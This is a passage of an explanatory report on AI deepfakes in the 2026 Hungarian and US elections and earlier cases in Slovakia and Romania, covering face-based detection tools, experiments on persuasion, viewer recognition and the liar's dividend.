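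The anonymous campaign on TikTok was harder for Magyar's staff to follow. Lee and Roache (2026), in *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, identified 34 accounts whose hundreds of AI videos attracted about 10 million views. Some featured talking animals. Thirteen videos used AI copies of the actors Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio and the boxer Jake Paul, so an alert would have gone to the celebrity shown, if he had enrolled, and not to Magyar. Six others, with 385,000 views in total, were fake news reports in which an invented newsreader and experts commented on real footage of Magyar looking annoyed.

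Whether the software would alert Magyar to those six videos depends on what it checks. His face in them is real, but other material is AI-generated. A system that checks the whole video for AI-generated material would send him an alert, while one that checks only the matching face would correctly classify it as real and send nothing.

TikTok banned the accounts after NewsGuard gave it a sample, and said they belonged to an operation it had already disrupted once. The accounts were easier to identify by their behaviour than by anyone's face, since 22 of the 34 had started on the same two days in January. In the last week of the campaign, *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints*, a digest by the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz, described another network of roughly 80 Facebook and TikTok pages spreading Fidesz's messages.

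Fidesz lost despite the videos' 28 million plays. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, gives several possible reasons. Voters may have disliked the technique, trusted Magyar more than the prime minister, grown tired of government disinformation, or heard warnings about manipulation in advance. The central message of the AI videos, that Tisza would drag Hungary into war, also failed to catch on. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* reports that the share of Hungarians who perceived an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. These causes cannot be separated after a single election.

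### The United States: attack advertisements with a known sender

In the November 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns openly used deepfakes in their advertising. By 11 October, campaigns and their allies had spent $137 million on 220 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*). The group's estimate for the 2024 elections was $50,000 (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

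These sums were a small part of campaign spending. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, puts all advertising spending at more than $10 billion, so the AI share was a little over 1%. The true share was probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers looked for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they missed ads without any of these. Of the 164 ads they had found by early September, 80% came from Republican candidates or groups supporting them, and 69% carried no notice about AI.

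James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an advertisement in which an AI Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis and draws in a Bible with crayon. The advertisement was based on Talarico's real remarks, and a notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in. In March, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had used an AI Talarico to recite his own old social media posts, with a label in what The Express Tribune (2026) calls an "easy-to-miss font". A third group used AI to show him singing as Maria from *The Sound of Music*.

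According to The Bulwark, Talarico's campaign could either condemn this last advertisement, which would have drawn more attention to it, or ignore it, which would have let it spread unanswered. By October, Talarico was responding in his own advertisements. In one, he walked among television sets playing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI".

Other candidates complained publicly. A Republican group's advertisement showed Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia getting beauty treatments, and he wanted it taken down. Zach Dembo, a candidate for the House of Representatives in Kentucky, said he had expected lies about his record but not about his appearance. They had limited legal protection. Solender counts four states that prohibit some political deepfakes and 27 more that require disclosure, but no federal law deals specifically with AI in political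 advertising. Georgia does not require disclosure, and the advertisements about Ossoff did not include any.

None of these candidates needed a face search to find the deepfakes, because their opponents were broadcasting them. TikTok does not accept political advertising, so its tool could at best have found copies that users had posted. In the United States, TikTok had announced only a test of the tool with creators. YouTube's tool was by then open to any adult with a channel, and Ossoff's opponents had put one of their deepfakes on YouTube. It is not known whether his campaign tried to use the tool.

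Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. These results fit the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But a party can lose for many reasons, and the advertisements might have lost Talarico votes even though he won. Republican strategists drew a different lesson, telling NPR that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had much left to try.

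### Slovakia and Romania: nothing for a face search to find

People who think a deepfake can swing an election usually point to Slovakia. Two days before the country's September 2023 parliamentary election, during the campaign silence, a fake audio recording spread on Facebook and TikTok. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, and the journalist Monika Tódová appeared to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Users shared it thousands of times, and the silence rules made it hard for Šimečka's party and the media to respond.

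Demény and colleagues see an effect in the result. In the last week, two polls had put the rival party, Smer, ahead by 1.5 and 0.5 percentage points, and it won by 4.9. That difference looks large, but it is roughly what sampling error alone can produce. For two parties with shares p₁ and p₂ in a poll of n people, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is about

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

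With two parties at around 20% and 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between them is 1.96 × √(0.4 / 1,000), or about 3.9 points. The polls missed the final gap by 3.4 and 4.4 points. Undecided voters or other events in the last days could also explain part of the miss. The recording may have cost Progressive Slovakia votes, but the polls can't show that it did, and Krekó and colleagues write only that it "might" have. TikTok's new tool would almost certainly have missed the recording because it was audio only.

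Romania's presidential election is an even clearer example of the limits of likeness detection. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom few polls had shown as a serious contender, came first in the November 2024 round, which was later annulled. Coordinated accounts had allegedly promoted him to a huge audience on TikTok, and that suspicion is behind the Commission's unfinished case. But the videos showed the real Georgescu, so the tool would have had nothing to report.

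### Political AI content without a real politician's face

Much political AI content doesn't imitate a real person. In February 2026 Ellenszél, a news outlet linked to Hungary's opposition Democratic Coalition, posted six very realistic videos in which invented Hungarians living abroad laughed as they promised to vote for Fidesz. The Democratic Coalition wanted to take away such people's right to vote. Each video got between 141,000 and 330,000 views. The unidentified owners of other pages paid to show AI war scenes in one constituency of about 76,000 voters, and four of the videos got at least 182,000 plays each there.

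Videos of invented voters may be more deceptive than a deepfake of a politician in a straitjacket. Viewers can compare a shocking statement attributed to Magyar with what he says elsewhere, but an invented voter has no record to check, and nobody can issue a denial. Platforms have to rely on AI labels for these videos because there is no enrolled person to alert.

Some content does contain a real face but falls outside the tool for other reasons:

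- **The person has died.** Before Indonesia's 2024 election, the party Golkar circulated an AI video of the former dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates, as NPR (2024) reported. Suharto died in 2008 and cannot take a live selfie.
- **The person isn't a public figure.** A pro-government Hungarian outlet published an AI picture of arrested Ukrainian bank officers that made them look like gangsters.
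- **The footage is real.** Fidesz's youth wing cut the beginning off a sentence by the Tisza politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, so that he seemed to support compulsory military service when he had said the opposite.

The third kind, misleading editing of genuine videos, was more important in Hungary than any deepfake. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a briefing based on Lakmusz's fact-checks, calls it the governing side's most important technique. A government pamphlet for pensioners later repeated the shortened quotation. The National Resistance Movement also put the real clip in its AI video about conscription, which made the invented scene look better supported.

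Neither the Wesleyan Media Project's total nor TikTok's removal figures show how common each kind is. The first combines deepfakes with AI-made scenery, and the second combines AI-generated with edited media. Researchers and journalists have described individual examples. Demény and colleagues discuss eight Hungarian videos that imitate real politicians and at least eleven that show only invented people. In Solender's survey of American advertisements, nearly every example imitates the opposing candidate, and the main exception shows a Tooth Fairy who can't afford to pay children in New York. Both selections favour striking material, so neither is a reliable sample, but they suggest that the mix varies a great deal between countries, as does the share of political AI content that a face search could find.

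### Do deepfakes change minds?

Experiments can show how deepfakes affect voters better than election results can, because researchers decide at random who sees the fake. For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021), Dobber and colleagues made a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat joking about the crucifixion and tested it in an experiment with 278 people. Those who saw it liked the politician less than a control group did, but their opinion of his party was about the same. The small group of religious viewers most likely to be offended by the joke also thought less of the party.

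So one short clip can damage a politician's image. But participants in the experiment had to watch it, answered questions straight afterwards and heard no denial. In a campaign, many voters would never see the clip, and some who did would hear the next day that it was fake. The experiment also didn't measure whether a slightly lower opinion of a politician changes a vote three weeks later.

A more recent study at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes were about as persuasive as real media and that viewers rated them as equally credible or more so, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Genuine political advertisements usually change few minds, so a deepfake that works as well as one might have only a small effect. However, a forger doesn't need the politician to have said anything damaging.

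Denials and labels undo only part of the harm. Demény and colleagues cite Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who found that deepfake videos continued to influence people even after a clear warning that they were fake. If that also holds during campaigns, removing or labeling a video after 400,000 views will still leave some viewers influenced by it, even though they know it was false.

### Can viewers recognise them?

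Many people can't always tell whether a political video is real. In late March 2026, shortly before Hungary's election, a polling company interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 Hungarian adults by telephone for Political Capital. Of these, 73% had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made or manipulated. Of those who had, 52% had sometimes been unsure whether a video was real, and 37% had believed one and only later learned that it was fake.

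The last figure is probably too low because it leaves out everybody who believed a fake and never found out. It also relies on respondents admitting a mistake, and 63% of them thought they could recognise AI videos, while only 14% thought the average user could.

Among Tisza supporters, 88% reported seeing AI videos, compared with 53% of Fidesz supporters. Facebook may have shown more of them to Tisza's voters, or Fidesz's voters may have seen just as many but mistaken more of them for real videos. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because respondents reported what they had noticed and were not tested with actual videos.

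The fact-checkers at Lakmusz were less worried. They considered most of the Hungarian AI content so easy to recognise that they checked only a few realistic cases, such as the pensions video. This is compatible with the survey, since a third of people could have fallen for one of those few. Experts they consulted also warned that an obviously artificial video can still stir strong emotions. The video of the soldier's execution, for example, can frighten people who know it isn't real.

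Chatbots may not be much help to voters trying to spot deepfakes. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots on false claims about elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made it themselves.

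### When politicians call real footage fake

Once voters know that anybody can fake a video, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is a deepfake. Legal scholars named this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd waiting for his opponent, Kamala Harris, at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although many reporters had seen the crowd.

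Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely denying a real scandal. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals followed by invented replies from the politicians. Claiming that the story was false won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective when they had seen a video.

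That result is reassuring, but it depends on people trusting video, and their trust may be falling. *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 2,005 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom watched a deepfake of Barack Obama. More of these viewers were left uncertain than deceived, and the uncertain ones trusted news on social media less. If a few more years of AI videos make voters as doubtful about footage as they already are about text, the lie could work for video as well.

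Warnings may speed this up. Demény and colleagues summarise research in which awareness of deepfakes made people more sceptical of all media without making them better at spotting fakes. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford University suggests that people who consume more artificial media may become less able to tell what is true and may care less about it.

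A likeness tool does little against the liar's dividend, the advantage politicians gain from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. It helps politicians find copies of their own faces, but it doesn't help a journalist prove that a recording is genuine. A politician could even use the tool to make a false denial more convincing, by announcing that she had reported the "deepfake" to TikTok, because many voters wouldn't know that the report proves nothing.

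### Has the danger been overstated?

In EDMO's briefing, published before the April vote, the Hungarian political scientist Botond Feledy argued that people worry about the wrong effect of disinformation. He saw far less evidence that it moves votes in a chosen direction on election day than that it divides societies and spreads conspiracy theories over many years. The results support his point about votes, since Connolly, Magyar and Talarico all won even though their opponents or anonymous forgers had faked statements by them.

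But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because forgers have most reason to attack candidates who are doing well. Connolly was the clear favourite when the fake withdrawal appeared, and a poll in March had Magyar's party ahead by 48% to 39%. We would expect leading candidates to win whether deepfakes had no effect or lowered each victim's vote share by two points. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare similar places or voters with different exposure to a fake. The Hungarian war videos that ran in only one constituency might make such a study possible.

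However, experiments with old, visibly flawed deepfakes may well underestimate what current ones can do, because the tools have changed quickly. Vaccari and Chadwick, and Dobber and colleagues, tested deepfakes from around 2020, when making a convincing one took skill and time. Now a campaign can produce dozens, and a forger can make a whole fake news bulletin with two presenters and a candidate. After the Connolly video, Barry Scannell, who advises the Irish government on AI, called such misuse a critical threat to democracy.

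Even with better tools, a forger still has to reach voters, convince them before a denial reaches them, and change whether or how they vote. All of this is difficult in a national race with a well-known victim. If the fake withdrawal's 30,000 views had all come from different Connolly supporters and had persuaded one in ten to stay at home, she would have lost 3,000 votes and still won by a landslide.

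The same 3,000 votes could easily decide a parliamentary seat or a mayor's race, where a little-known victim may not hear of the video in time. All the well-documented cases involve prominent politicians, national parties or expensive advertising, partly because journalists and researchers notice those, and nobody knows how many smaller fakes have gone unrecorded.
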